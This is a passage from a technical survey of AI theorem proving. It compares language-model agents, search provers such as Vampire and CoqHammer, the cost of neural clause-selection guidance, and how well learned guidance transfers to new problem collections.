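One of the nine, from 1970, asks for an infinite set of positive whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must not be too sparse, so for every large N it has to contain at least some fixed multiple of √N numbers up to N. The agent built it from blocks of numbers, with large gaps between the blocks. Take a number a from the set and two larger ones, b and c. There are two cases:

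- **All three are in the same block.** The numbers in a block differ by at most 10%, so b + c is more than 2a but less than 3a, and a cannot divide it.
- **At least one of b and c is in a later block.** Each block has its own odd prime, which divides every number in the block and leaves a remainder of 1 for every number in later blocks. The prime therefore divides a, but b + c leaves a remainder of 1 or 2. So a cannot divide b + c here either.

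The agent's proof also keeps evenly spaced triples out of each block, which is unnecessary for this argument. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can accept one that is more complicated than necessary.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler versions on the nine problems that the full version had solved. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine. The full version cost between a fifth and half as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. They expect the full version's advantage to shrink as models improve. They did not run the simpler versions on the other 344 problems, so the comparison does not show whether the basic agent would have solved any of them.

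The study also measured what AlphaProof adds as a tool. AlphaProof was useful on a problem about two sets of numbers, those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those with only these digits in base 4. The question was whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers, under a precise definition of "share". The model predicted that the answer was no and divided the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three of them. The model assessed the fourth as too big a step and split it into parts, all of which AlphaProof proved.

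However, the basic agent did about equally well with and without AlphaProof on four of the six problems that the researchers examined most closely, and AlphaProof made it more efficient on the other two. AlphaProof solved none of the nine problems by itself, and the weaker Gemini 3.0 Flash solved none even with AlphaProof as a tool. The strength of the language model therefore mattered far more than access to the prover. But AlphaProof is a learned system that searches through Lean tactics, so the study provides little evidence about what Vampire or an SMT solver would have added.

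The strongest evidence for simple agents comes from *OEIS Open*, which tested newer models, without access to AlphaProof, on the same 492 conjectures in August 2026. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), more than three times as many as DeepMind's full agent. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On average, a solution cost around $10 or less with each model and about $10 with DeepMind's agent.

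One of the disproofs concerns the numbers 2^k − k, which begin 2 − 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3. In 2013, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured a limit on how many of them are needed to obtain every possible remainder on division by n. For n = 550,172, a model proved that the remainder 63,945 does not appear among the first 17,135,926 numbers, which is just enough to break the conjectured limit. The disproof cost $56 and combined an argument about repeating remainders with a long calculation that Lean could check.

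Better models probably explain much of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model in DeepMind's agent. The 147 may also include some conjectures whose Lean statements are faulty, which could make them easier. DeepMind's researchers had reviewed the statements of their 44, but nobody did this for the 147. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention before.

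Still, *OEIS Open* found that neither a more sophisticated agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers raised the success rate on a random sample of 100 conjectures. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the rate by roughly ten percentage points. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of the 100.

Models have since solved more prominent problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI published results by its model Astra on ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each.

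### Search tactics inside the proof assistant

Even these agents are rarely limited to a proof checker. In the example of n + 0 = n, the model stopped writing out the proof and called *omega* to find it. Lean also has a more general tactic, *grind*, which works like a small SMT solver. It tracks which terms must be equal, creates useful instances of known theorems, splits the problem into cases and has built-in procedures for arithmetic. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) studies machine learning inside this tactic, which is a form of internal guidance.

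In practice, a "checker-only" agent uses no outside provers such as Vampire, but it still relies on search by the proof assistant's built-in tactics. The question is how much outside provers add to those tactics.

*Sledgehammering Without ATPs* (2025) measured this in Isabelle, without a language model. It compared the usual Sledgehammer, which sends facts to outside provers, with a version that sends them only to 13 of Isabelle's built-in tactics. The test used 5,000 goals from 20 collections of proofs. Both versions select the facts automatically, and the new one passes on at most 64.

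| Tools | Goals proved |
|---|---|
| Built-in tactics, without selected facts | 28.5% |
| Built-in tactics, with selected facts | 46.8% |
| Outside provers | 72.1% |
| Outside provers and built-in tactics | 74.6% |

The outside provers raised the share of goals proved by 27.8 percentage points over what the built-in tactics could prove, even with selected facts. This is partly because the outside provers can handle hundreds of facts, whereas many built-in tactics become slow with more than a few dozen. Similarly, Vampire-Hammer proved many theorems in Lean that *grind* and four other tools could not.

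Built-in tactics often finish in a few milliseconds, whereas the outside provers typically needed about 0.65 seconds. Built-in tactics also proved some goals that the outside provers could not. One such goal, from a proof of Khovanskii's theorem in combinatorics, was to show that an operation for combining lists is associative. The outside provers ran out of time, but a built-in tactic proved it in one line once it had the right facts.

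A strong language model could narrow the gap between the two, because it can choose a few relevant facts itself and divide a goal until each part is easy enough for a built-in tactic. The Isabelle experiment cannot show how much the gap would narrow, because its goals came from finished human proofs and a simple program chose the facts.

### The same model with and without a search prover

The most direct way to measure what a search prover adds is to give the same model the same theorems with and without it. *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* did this in the course of testing its mined lemmas. It used a simple agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, without its extended reasoning mode. The agent retrieved relevant lemmas, wrote a proof in Rocq and repaired errors. With CoqHammer switched on, it always tried the hammer first. These are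 the numbers of theorems proved without any mined lemmas:

| Project | Theorems | CoqHammer alone | Agent alone | Agent with CoqHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 1,000 | 293 | 363 | 502 |
| Coq-Art | 947 | 446 | 584 | 667 |
| VFA | 260 | 63 | 105 | 128 |
| Ext-Lib | 187 | 78 | 76 | 104 |
| Total | 2,394 | 880 | 1,128 | 1,401 |

With CoqHammer, the agent proved 24% more theorems. It also used 23% fewer tokens, 13.8 million instead of 18.0 million, because it did not need the model for theorems that the hammer had already proved. The gain in theorems proved was largest on CompCert, the verified compiler, at 38%. It was only 14% on Coq-Art, which comes from a textbook, perhaps because the model had seen more proofs of that kind in training.

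The agent in this test had a very small token budget. Without CoqHammer, it used about 7,500 tokens per theorem, while the minimal Lean agent used 4.2 million per PutnamBench problem. The Putnam problems are much harder, but with more attempts, the agent would probably have proved some of the theorems that only CoqHammer could prove here. The test is therefore better evidence that a hammer saves work than that it lets a model prove theorems it otherwise could not.

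Thor and the system for verifying seL4 gained even more from Sledgehammer. But Thor dates from 2022 and the seL4 system uses a small model, so both results are weak evidence about leading models.

Comparable tests on strong models from 2026 are scarce. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 without CoqHammer, with ordinary CoqHammer, and with a version that includes mined tactics. The agent had ten minutes per theorem and was told to try the prover first and write its own proof only if that failed. As described earlier, the mined tactics brought a small gain over ordinary CoqHammer. If this gain is not due to chance, a stronger search prover could still help a fairly recent model within a fixed time. No test of this kind covers the strongest models of late 2026.

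The evidence is clearer that recent agents benefit from a specialised prover that is itself a language model. *AIProver* (2026) describes an agent that searches for and writes Lean proofs, while a general coding agent plans the work and breaks it into parts. On tasks that involve translating research mathematics into Lean, adding the proving agent raised Claude Code's success rate from 41.9% to 79.8% and OpenAI's Codex's from 34.1% to 62.4%. Claude Code reached 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent, an existing Lean system, so a large part of the gain does not depend on AIProver's particular design.

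These results are evidence against the claim that a strong model needs little besides a checker, at least for long formalisation projects. But they do not show that such a model needs a traditional search prover. The reason could equally be that general models still write Lean code inefficiently, in which case the benefit may shrink as these models improve.

Language models can also prove theorems that hammers cannot. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, reports that his system for Isabelle, which can run on an ordinary computer, proves certain lemmas on which Sledgehammer fails. Such failures are expected when a proof needs induction or an invented construction. A hammer's success rate by itself is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a model. The hammer adds only the theorems that the model cannot prove, so a weaker hammer could be more valuable than a stronger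 one whose successes the model can match.

One reason for the lack of direct tests may be that different groups of researchers work on the two kinds of tool. In *ATP-related tactics VS AI automation* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, a user called V S asked whether AI had left any role for other automation. Jason Rute, who had worked on a learned prover for Rocq, replied that this was hard to judge, and that the two communities did not talk, went to different conferences and did not address each other's work very well. A few days later he said that this might have been slightly misleading, since many language-model systems use hammers and many hammers use machine learning to select facts. But he maintained that people used little of this research in practice.

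Even an agent that has a hammer may not use it, as happened in the Megalodon experiment that Kaliszyk describes. Two agents based on ChatGPT and two based on Claude competed to prove theorems in algebraic topology. They earned tokens for each theorem they finished and could offer one another rewards for smaller lemmas. In a run of about two days in February 2026, their shared file grew from 18,330 lines to 168,618, although many theorems remained unproved.

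The agents made progress without Megalodon's automation. But this is weak evidence that search provers have become unnecessary, because Megalodon's hammer is much more limited than Isabelle's and would have left the agents with much of the work.

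## Whether better choices repay their cost

A network takes time to score clauses, and a call to a prover takes time whether or not it succeeds. Either can improve the choices made in a search and still slow the search down if it takes more time than it saves.

### A break-even rule for guidance inside a prover

Suppose that an ordinary prover needs N selection steps to find a proof, and that each step takes time t. With a network's guidance it needs only M steps. But each step generates g new clauses, and the network takes time c to score each one, so a guided step takes t + gc. Guidance saves time if M(t + gc) is less than Nt, which means:

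N/M > 1 + gc/t

The right-hand side is the slowdown per step, and the network must cut the number of steps by more than this factor.

For example, suppose a step takes one millisecond and generates 20 clauses. A simple classifier that needs 10 microseconds per clause, like the first ENIGMA, adds 0.2 milliseconds per step, so it saves time overall if it cuts the number of steps by a factor of more than 1.2. A large network that needs a millisecond per clause adds 20 milliseconds and has to cut the steps by a factor of more than 21. In the domino problem with ten irrelevant rows, perfect selection reduced the rounds from 123 to 13, a factor of about 9.5. A cut of that size would easily make up for the time the classifier adds, but not for the time the network adds.

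The rule treats g and t as constant, which makes it too strict for long searches. In most searches both grow, because each selected clause can combine with a growing number of processed ones. If the total number of generated clauses grows with the square of the number of steps, and generating and scoring them takes nearly all the time, then halving the steps reduces the work to a quarter. The network then only has to cut the steps by a factor of 4.6, the square root of the slowdown, instead of 21, so a 9.5-fold cut is enough.

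A network that runs once before the search, as in some SAT solvers, doesn't slow down the search steps. It reduces the total time if it shortens the search by more than the time it takes to run.

### Search steps and seconds

Early neural guidance made good choices but took too long to make them. Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019), in *ENIGMA-NG*, measured the two effects separately. They gave E ten seconds on one processor core for each of 2,078 Mizar problems, and let a learned model choose about half of the clauses. They tried a linear classifier, a set of decision trees, and a neural network that computes a vector for each term from the vectors of its parts:

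| Guidance | Clauses processed | Speed | Slowdown | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,086 |
| Linear classifier | 91% | 56% | 1.8 | 1,210 |
| Decision trees | 59% | 43% | 2.3 | 1,256 |
| Neural network | 69% | 7% | 14 | 1,197 |

The second column is an average over the 898 problems that every version solved. The speed is the number of clauses each version generated, relative to ordinary E, on the 681 problems where every version ran out of time.

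The neural network cut the steps by a factor of about 1.4 but made E 14 times slower. Given these figures, none of the three models should have helped E solve more problems under the simple rule, and only the trees should have under the version with the square root. Yet all three did.

An average over problems that every version solves leaves out the ones where guidance matters most. On an easy problem, a slow search still finishes within ten seconds, so the lost time doesn't affect the score. On a hard problem, ordinary E may search so unproductively that more time hardly helps. With 300 seconds instead of ten, it solved only 51 more problems. With the network, E solved 119 problems in ten seconds that ordinary E had not, and failed on eight that ordinary E had solved. Ordinary E could not solve at least 68 of those 119 even in 30 times as long. On these, the network must have cut the number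 of steps by a factor far greater than 1.4.

Counting search steps can make neural guidance look better than it is, because the count ignores the time spent running the network. Comparing running times only on problems that the prover solves both with and without guidance can make guidance look worse than it is. The number of problems solved within a fixed real time is a better measure than either, because it reflects both the slower steps and the better choices.

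### Caching, batching and filtering

Most of the later progress came from lowering c, the time needed to score a clause. One method is caching. Many clauses share terms, so once the network has computed a vector for f(a), E can store it and reuse it in later clauses that contain f(a). In the ENIGMA-NG experiment, this reduced E's slowdown from a factor of 28 to a factor of 14. Suda uses the same method in Vampire, where the large graph network runs only once per problem. His system also postpones the remaining small computations until it can do many of them in a single matrix operation.

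Smaller inputs help too. The classifier and the trees in ENIGMA-NG worked with about 32,000 features of clauses. Feature hashing assigns these features to fewer slots and adds up the values of those that share a slot. The trees solved as many problems with 8,000 slots as without hashing, and they solved 1,232 with 1,000 slots. Blaauwbroek and colleagues describe hashing as an important step towards training ENIGMA on much larger collections.

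Graph networks are harder to speed up because they run best on large batches, and a single search produces fairly small ones. Goertzel and colleagues solved this in 2021 with a server that keeps the network loaded on four graphics cards and works for many copies of E at once. It combines up to eight requests at a time, and waits a hundredth of a second for more if fewer have arrived. In searches that ran out of time, E generated about 17,000 clauses in 60 seconds of processor time without the server, and nearly four times as many in half that time with it.

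They also put a fast set of decision trees in front of the network to reject the least promising clauses. In the earlier example, the network needs a millisecond per clause. If a filter needs 10 microseconds per clause and passes a quarter of the clauses to the network, the average time per clause falls to 260 microseconds, and the slowdown falls from a factor of 21 to 6.2. In their test, the filter raised the number of solved problems from 1,529 to 1,640 out of 2,896, in roughly the same real time.

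### The cost of training

The break-even rule also leaves out training. Goertzel and colleagues trained their decision trees in 27 minutes on 30 processors, while the graph network took about 15 hours on a high-end graphics card. A slow network also solves fewer problems in each training round, so it produces fewer proofs to learn from. The researchers argue that this is why a slightly weaker but faster model often does better in the end.

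Chvalovský and colleagues also trained a single network for Vampire on problems from TPTP, Mizar, Isabelle and CoqHammer. Training took 17 days, compared with a day and a half for TPTP alone. The joint network did almost as well on each collection as a network trained only on that collection.

Training it on a 128-core server took up to 52,000 core-hours, or about 41 minutes on one core for each of the 75,500 training problems, compared with the 12 seconds Vampire gets to solve one. Someone who only wanted to solve those problems once could instead have run ordinary Vampire for 41 minutes on each.

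If training takes F core-seconds and the network saves s core-seconds per problem, it makes up for its training time after F/s problems. If the joint network saved five core-seconds per problem, this would take about 38 million problems. That is a lot for one research group but less so for a hammer with many users, and the network is easy to distribute because it is only about a megabyte. The calculation leaves out problems that ordinary Vampire would never solve, which are the main reason to train a network.

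### When to try the prover first

A different rule applies when a language model is in charge. Suppose that the model's own attempt at a theorem costs L. A call to a search prover costs h and succeeds with probability p. If the system tries the prover first and uses the model only when the prover fails, the expected cost is h + (1 − p)L. This is less than L if:

h < pL

A hammer call that lasts 30 seconds and succeeds a quarter of the time saves time on average if the model would otherwise take ten minutes, because pL is 150 seconds. If the model would take only one minute, pL is 15 seconds and the call wastes time on average.

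The rule is much easier to satisfy when cost is measured in money rather than time. At an assumed price of five cents per hour for a processor core, the 30-second hammer call costs about $0.0004. If the model costs 17 cents per theorem, trying the hammer first saves money even if it succeeds only once in 400 tries. A system can avoid most of the delay by running the hammer and the model at the same time, although this means paying for some model output that it doesn't need.

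The rule assumes that the model's attempt takes the same amount of computation whether or not the prover would have succeeded. In practice, provers tend to solve theorems that are also easy for a model. In the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet described earlier, CoqHammer alone proved 37% of the theorems but reduced the agent's token use by only 23%, which suggests that the model needed fewer tokens than average for those theorems.

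Another assumption is that a failed call gives the model no useful information, which makes the rule too strict for some tools. AlphaProof, for example, sometimes proves that a claim is false, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent passes this result to the language model. The rule also leaves out the benefit of proving theorems that only the prover can prove.

Even short prover calls take a long time in total if a system makes too many of them. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, describe Quarry, a system for Rocq that first runs CoqHammer on each lemma for up to 30 seconds. If CoqHammer fails, a language model proposes several ways to split the lemma into smaller ones. If Quarry chose between these proposals by running CoqHammer on every lemma in them, five proposals of four lemmas each could take ten minutes, which is Quarry's entire time limit for a theorem.

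Quarry therefore uses a quick estimate of each lemma's difficulty, based on features such as the complexity of the definitions it mentions, and starts with the proposal that looks easiest. For example, Quarry proved a theorem about when removing a node from a graph leaves the graph's maximum degree unchanged. CoqHammer failed on the whole theorem, and so did eight complete proofs by GPT-5.2, even though all eight had a sensible overall plan. Quarry split the theorem, in several stages, into a tree of 12 goals, and CoqHammer or a simple induction proved the ones that needed no further splitting. On three sets of theorems, Quarry proved 7 to 13 percentage points more than the best competing system in the same ten minutes.

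Some provers are expensive to call. AlphaProof cost Tsoukalas and colleagues about $60 per problem, and one of the calls they show took ten minutes. Using it is worth the money only if it saves more than $60 of the language model's work on a problem or finds a proof that the model would miss.

### What a proof by a language model costs

Language models' proof attempts have quickly become cheaper. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a free public service in which the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes Lean proofs. It proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average of 17 cents each, including failed attempts. The service runs on research computers, so this average is an estimate based on DeepSeek's off-peak token prices. Other systems that solve at least 99% of PutnamBench mostly report costs between $3.52 and $74 per problem.

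Open problems cost far more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems, chosen in advance for their mathematical interest, with a budget of up to $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

The table sets these costs beside those of a guided search prover:

| System | Problems | Solved | Cost per problem | Typical time |
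|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Vampire | Mizar test problems | 3,101 of 5,000 | about 12 seconds of one core | up to 12 seconds |
| EUREKA | conditions from program verification | 585 of 600 | $0.10 | 27 minutes |
| EUREKA | PutnamBench | 670 of 672 | $0.17 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | open Erdős problems | 2 of 68 | up to $300 | not given |

EUREKA's times are medians for the problems it solved. At five cents per core-hour, Vampire's 12 seconds cost less than $0.0002, about a thousandth of what EUREKA spends on a Putnam problem. This doesn't make Vampire a cheap substitute, because the Mizar problems come with the facts that the human proof used, while many Putnam problems need an invented construction or an induction. But because prover calls cost so much less, it is worth having a language model make many of them if even a few succeed.

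The time figures support the same conclusion. EUREKA spends 86% of its running time generating text with the model and 9% waiting for Lean. A faster proof checker would therefore save little time, but a search prover could save more by replacing some of the model's work.

Averages also hide large differences between problems. EUREKA's median cost for a solved Putnam problem was eight cents, but the most expensive 1% cost at least 18 times as much and took more than nine hours. The same is true of the first rule. In both cases, a tool that helps with a few very expensive problems can be worth more than one that saves a little on most problems.

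### Why published costs are hard to compare

Some reports count only the cost of successes. In *OEIS Open*, the average of $10 per solution for Claude Opus 4.8 excludes the cost of the 345 conjectures on which it failed. If it reached the $50 limit on each of those, the average would be about $127 per resolved conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few hundred dollars per solved problem, which excludes the cost of the 344 Erdős problems on which their agent failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* includes failures and puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

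Other reports leave out hardware. When Goertzel and colleagues moved their network to graphics cards, E's processor time no longer included the time the network took, so they also compared the two versions by real time. The version with graphics cards solved 11.5% more problems, but it ran for about 34 minutes in total, compared with 27.5 for the version without them, and it used four graphics cards. A stricter test would have given the other version additional processors that cost as much as the cards.

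Time limits often differ too, as in the test of mined tactics, and a single "attempt" can mean very different amounts of work. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that one attempt by the Goedel-Architect system allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by the minimal Lean agent allows 50 rounds. The published results count each of these as a single attempt.

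Converting hardware use into dollars adds further uncertainty. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs about $169 per Putnam problem, based on running one graphics card for ten days at 70 cents an hour. Ganguly and colleagues cite a different estimate, $300, for the same system.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Moalla and colleagues tried to remove these differences by fixing the language model, setting a dollar limit and counting failures. Their system, h1, is a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file and reads the errors. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which uses a more elaborate plan, solved 597 with the same model at $1.47, and it had four attempts and started from informal proofs.

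The program around the models can change which one looks better. In the minimal Lean agent, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5. In h1, it did better than Opus for the same money, because h1 uses Lean and cached text more efficiently.

An agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every turn, and providers charge much less for cached text, the part the model has already processed. In EUREKA's successful runs, cached text made up 97% of all tokens but only a fifth of the cost. If it were ten times as expensive, the cost per Putnam problem would rise from 17 to 45 cents.

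In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared their system with an agent that works in one long conversation. LEVER splits a theorem into lemmas and continues with whichever partial proof seems cheapest to finish. Both systems used the same model and had a limit of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.95, while the other agent solved 80.0% at an average of $1.44.

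The researchers calculated both costs as if 90% of the input had been cached. The actual rates were about 86% for LEVER and 94% for the other agent, because a long conversation reuses more text. At those rates, input tokens would have cost about 29% more for LEVER and about 28% less for the other agent, so the real difference in cost was probably smaller. The researchers also chose problems that had been fairly expensive for the other agent in an earlier run, which could favour LEVER. LEVER's higher success rate is still a substantial advantage.

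A fair test of what a search prover adds to a language model would use the same model, theorems and library with and without the prover. Both versions would have the same limit on elapsed time and the same budget for tokens, processors and graphics cards, including those used in failed attempts. The version without the prover could spend what it saves on more attempts. For a learned prover, the researchers would also have to report the training cost and how many problems they expect to spread it over. They would need to repeat the test at several budgets, since a prover that helps with a budget of ten cents per theorem may add nothing with ten dollars.

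## Whether learned guidance carries over to new problems and full-strength provers

Most tests of guided provers favour the network because the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems and the prover runs a single strategy. In practice, people may have different kinds of problems and usually run a portfolio of strategies. Chvalovský and colleagues studied both situations in Vampire.

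### Four networks on unfamiliar collections

Each network, trained on one of TPTP, Mizar, Isabelle or CoqHammer, was run on the other three collections. Vampire's default strategy and the time limit stayed the same. The networks ignore the names of symbols, so unfamiliar names could not have hurt their performance.

As training went on, each network improved on the collection it was trained on and got worse on the others. In 11 of the 12 cases where Vampire used a network trained on a different collection, it eventually solved fewer problems than with no network.

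The exception was the TPTP network, which helped on Mizar problems. But 1,840 of the problems in TPTP, about 12%, come from Mizar. When the researchers trained a new network without these problems, its results on Mizar soon fell below those of the default strategy too. TPTP also contains 1,276 problems from Isabelle's Sledgehammer, but these were not enough to make the TPTP network useful on the Isabelle collection.

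The clarity of this result surprised the researchers, especially for TPTP, whose problems come from many sources over several decades. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with the quirks of an encoding (the way a translator turns a theorem into formulas) and learn much less about guiding a prover in general.

For example, the Mizar and Isabelle problems record the types of objects differently. Suppose that the domino problem also involved objects that are not dominoes. The Mizar problems use type guards, which would add a condition to the rule about falling:

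not domino(x) or not P(x) or P(f(x))

The Isabelle problems use type tags, which would instead put a label around each term, roughly like this:

not P(tag(domino, x)) or P(tag(domino, f(x)))

The two rules have the same meaning, but their graphs have different shapes. With guards, the prover also needs extra inferences to remove the added conditions. A network that learned when to make those inferences could not use that knowledge on a problem with tags.

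This explanation is unproven. Chvalovský and colleagues examined individual problems by letting one network guide the search while a second scored the same clauses without influencing it. On a problem about common-sense reasoning, the search guided by the TPTP network found a proof after about 160 selections, and no proof clause ranked much below 50th in the queue. The CoqHammer network would have ranked one of those clauses about 8,000th. The network unfamiliar with a problem usually ranked many of the proof clauses badly, but the researchers found no dominant cause.

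One of their examples suggests that training data matters as well as the encoding. TPTP has two versions of one Mizar theorem, a short one with only the facts needed for the human proof and a long one that adds many irrelevant facts. The Mizar network proved the short version in 338 selections, while the TPTP network needed 389. Only the TPTP network proved the long version. The Mizar network may have failed because it had trained only on short versions, but the TPTP network also had the advantage that both versions were in its training collection.

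The CoqHammer results fit the idea that encodings matter, since that network nearly doubled the number of problems solved in software packages it had not trained on, which used the same encoding as its training problems. But the four collections also differ in subject and difficulty. Researchers could test the idea more directly on the Isabelle problems, which are available in two encodings, by training a network on one encoding and testing it on the other.

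Ordinary strategies carried over somewhat better than networks. The researchers searched Vampire's options for the best strategy on each collection. The TPTP and Mizar strategies each beat the default on both of those collections but did worse than the default on Isabelle and CoqHammer. The CoqHammer strategy also beat the default on Isabelle, but the Isabelle strategy did slightly worse than the default on CoqHammer.

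### One network for all four collections

The researchers' remedy was the joint network described earlier, which they trained on all four collections. This table compares it with the four dedicated networks:

| Collection | Problems solved, relative to the dedicated network |
|---|---|
| TPTP | 100.0% |
| Mizar | 99.4% |
| Isabelle | 101.4% |
| CoqHammer | 95.3% |

The joint network was no larger than the others, so lack of capacity had not been the main obstacle. Chvalovský and colleagues think the graph network that runs before the search probably identifies the kind of problem, so that the later parts can score clauses to suit it.

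If so, the joint network may have learned four separate skills rather than one general skill. Finding out would require testing it on a fifth collection with a different encoding, which the researchers did not do. This may not matter much in practice, because a hammer's developers know which encoding it uses and can train the network on problems in that encoding.

### NIAGRA's claim of transfer

Earlier work had seemed more encouraging. *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) presented NIAGRA, which guides E with four networks, each paired with different prover settings. Like the networks in Vampire, these networks ignore names and process the whole problem once before the search. The researchers trained NIAGRA on one collection, tested it on another, and reported that it beat other learned systems by up to 28%.

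Two of their three collections, MPTP and M2k, come from Mizar. The third is a subset of TPTP. This table sets their transfer results beside their own results for ordinary E, which had the same limit of 100 seconds:

| Trained on | Tested on | NIAGRA | Ordinary E |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2k | MPTP | 64.5% | 63.7% |
| MPTP | M2k | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| TPTP | MPTP | 48.7% | 63.7% |
| TPTP | M2k | 86.6% | 97.0% |
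| MPTP | TPTP | 50.8% | 81.5% |
| M2k | TPTP | 53.6% | 81.5% |

NIAGRA beat E only once, by less than a percentage point, and in that case both collections came from Mizar. Some of what the networks learned did carry over, since NIAGRA solved 86.6% of the M2k problems after training on TPTP and 68.8% without training. But this was not enough to match E's hand-written rules. The 28% figure comes from a comparison with TRAIL, an earlier learned system, not with an ordinary prover.

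*Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2021), which presents TRAIL, tested transfer only between the two Mizar collections. After training on M2k, TRAIL solved 1,048 MPTP problems, slightly more than the 1,036 that E solved in the same study. Fokoue and colleagues later ran a newer version of E in a stronger mode that tries several strategies, and it solved 1,324 with the same time limit. Whether TRAIL's guidance carried over well enough to be useful therefore depends on which configuration of E it is compared with.

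Chvalovský and colleagues also criticise the TPTP subset in NIAGRA's test because Fokoue and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. They add that it has fewer than a thousand problems, but this seems to be a mistake. The subset has 1,955 problems, and the lower number matches the total for its ten largest subject areas.

### What guidance adds to a portfolio

A network can also help much less when the prover is already strong. NIAGRA solved 75.5% of MPTP problems, against 73.0% for Vampire in its competition mode, which runs a portfolio of strategies. But NIAGRA solved slightly fewer problems than Vampire on M2k and TPTP, even though it had trained on each collection.

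Chvalovský and colleagues examined this more closely with five strategies for TPTP, which they chose to solve different problems. They trained a separate network for each. The table shows how many of the 15,500 problems at least one strategy solved, as they added the strategies one by one:

| Strategies used | Without networks | With networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,265 | 11,264 | 21.6% |
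| 2 | 10,091 | 11,698 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 10,389 | 11,796 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 10,632 | 12,134 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 10,719 | 12,207 | 13.9% |

The gain shrinks because a network and a second strategy can solve some of the same problems. Suppose the first strategy misses a proof because it selects long clauses too late. A network could fix this, but so could another strategy that selects clauses in a different order. Once the portfolio contains that strategy, the network adds nothing on that problem.

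Networks also make the strategies more alike. Ordinary strategies differ partly in how they select clauses, but guided Vampire ignores those settings because the network selects clauses instead. The fourth strategy still added 338 problems with guidance, probably because it is the only one of the five that discards seemingly irrelevant axioms before the search, a step that the network does not replace because it only orders clauses.

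However, the same table strongly supports guidance. One guided strategy solved more problems than all five ordinary strategies combined, even though running those five takes up to five times as long.

The researchers then built much larger portfolios. Their search method picks an unsolved problem, tries random strategies on it until one works, improves that strategy on the same problem, and runs the result on the whole collection. Two servers ran this search for 20 days, one with ordinary strategies and the other with guided ones. The ordinary search found 569 strategies that together solved 12,720 problems, while the guided search found 244 that solved 13,195. The two portfolios combined solved 13,247 problems, which is 4.1% more than the ordinary strategies alone but only 52 more than the guided strategies alone.

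From these results, the researchers calculated the best order in which to run the strategies and how long to run each. In about ten seconds, a schedule of ordinary strategies would solve 67.8% of the problems, and one that also included guided strategies would solve 76.1%. That is 12.2% more problems, about three times the gain with unlimited time. Ten seconds is enough for only a few strategies, so a better choice of clauses matters more. The combined schedule would finish in roughly half an hour on one core, and the ordinary schedule would take about a quarter longer.

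Guidance should therefore be most useful in a hammer, where people or language models want a quick answer, and less useful for someone who can let a large portfolio run for half an hour. The gains may be smaller on new problems, since the TPTP results again come from problems used in training.

### Language models and unfamiliar definitions

Language models train on far more varied data than a clause-selection network, but they can still struggle with a new project. Most of their Lean training examples use Mathlib's definitions. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on these definitions. They took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch. They rewrote every exercise with Mathlib's definitions, and experts checked that the two versions matched.

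One exercise is to prove that induction works in reverse: if a property holds for a number n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. In Mathlib, a model can use existing facts about the order of the natural numbers. Tao's version defines the natural numbers anew, and defines "m ≤ n" to mean that n = m + a for some a, so the model has to prove some basic facts itself. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's.

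The table shows the share of exercises that each model solved at least once. The first three models had 128 attempts per exercise, and the last three, which are general-purpose models, had eight:

| Model | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
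| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 47.3% |

The specialised provers lost about 26 percentage points on average, and the general models about 17. The specialised provers' loss depended heavily on how many new definitions an exercise needed. They did equally well on both versions when an exercise needed none, but on exercises with ten or more, they solved 53% with Mathlib's definitions and 6% with Tao's.

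Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalise poorly to unfamiliar definitions. This is probably right, but part of the gap must come from missing lemmas. Each exercise came with only the definitions and other material needed to state it, so the models had to work without the many useful lemmas that Mathlib provides. The proof about reverse induction is longer without them, even for someone who understands Tao's definitions perfectly.

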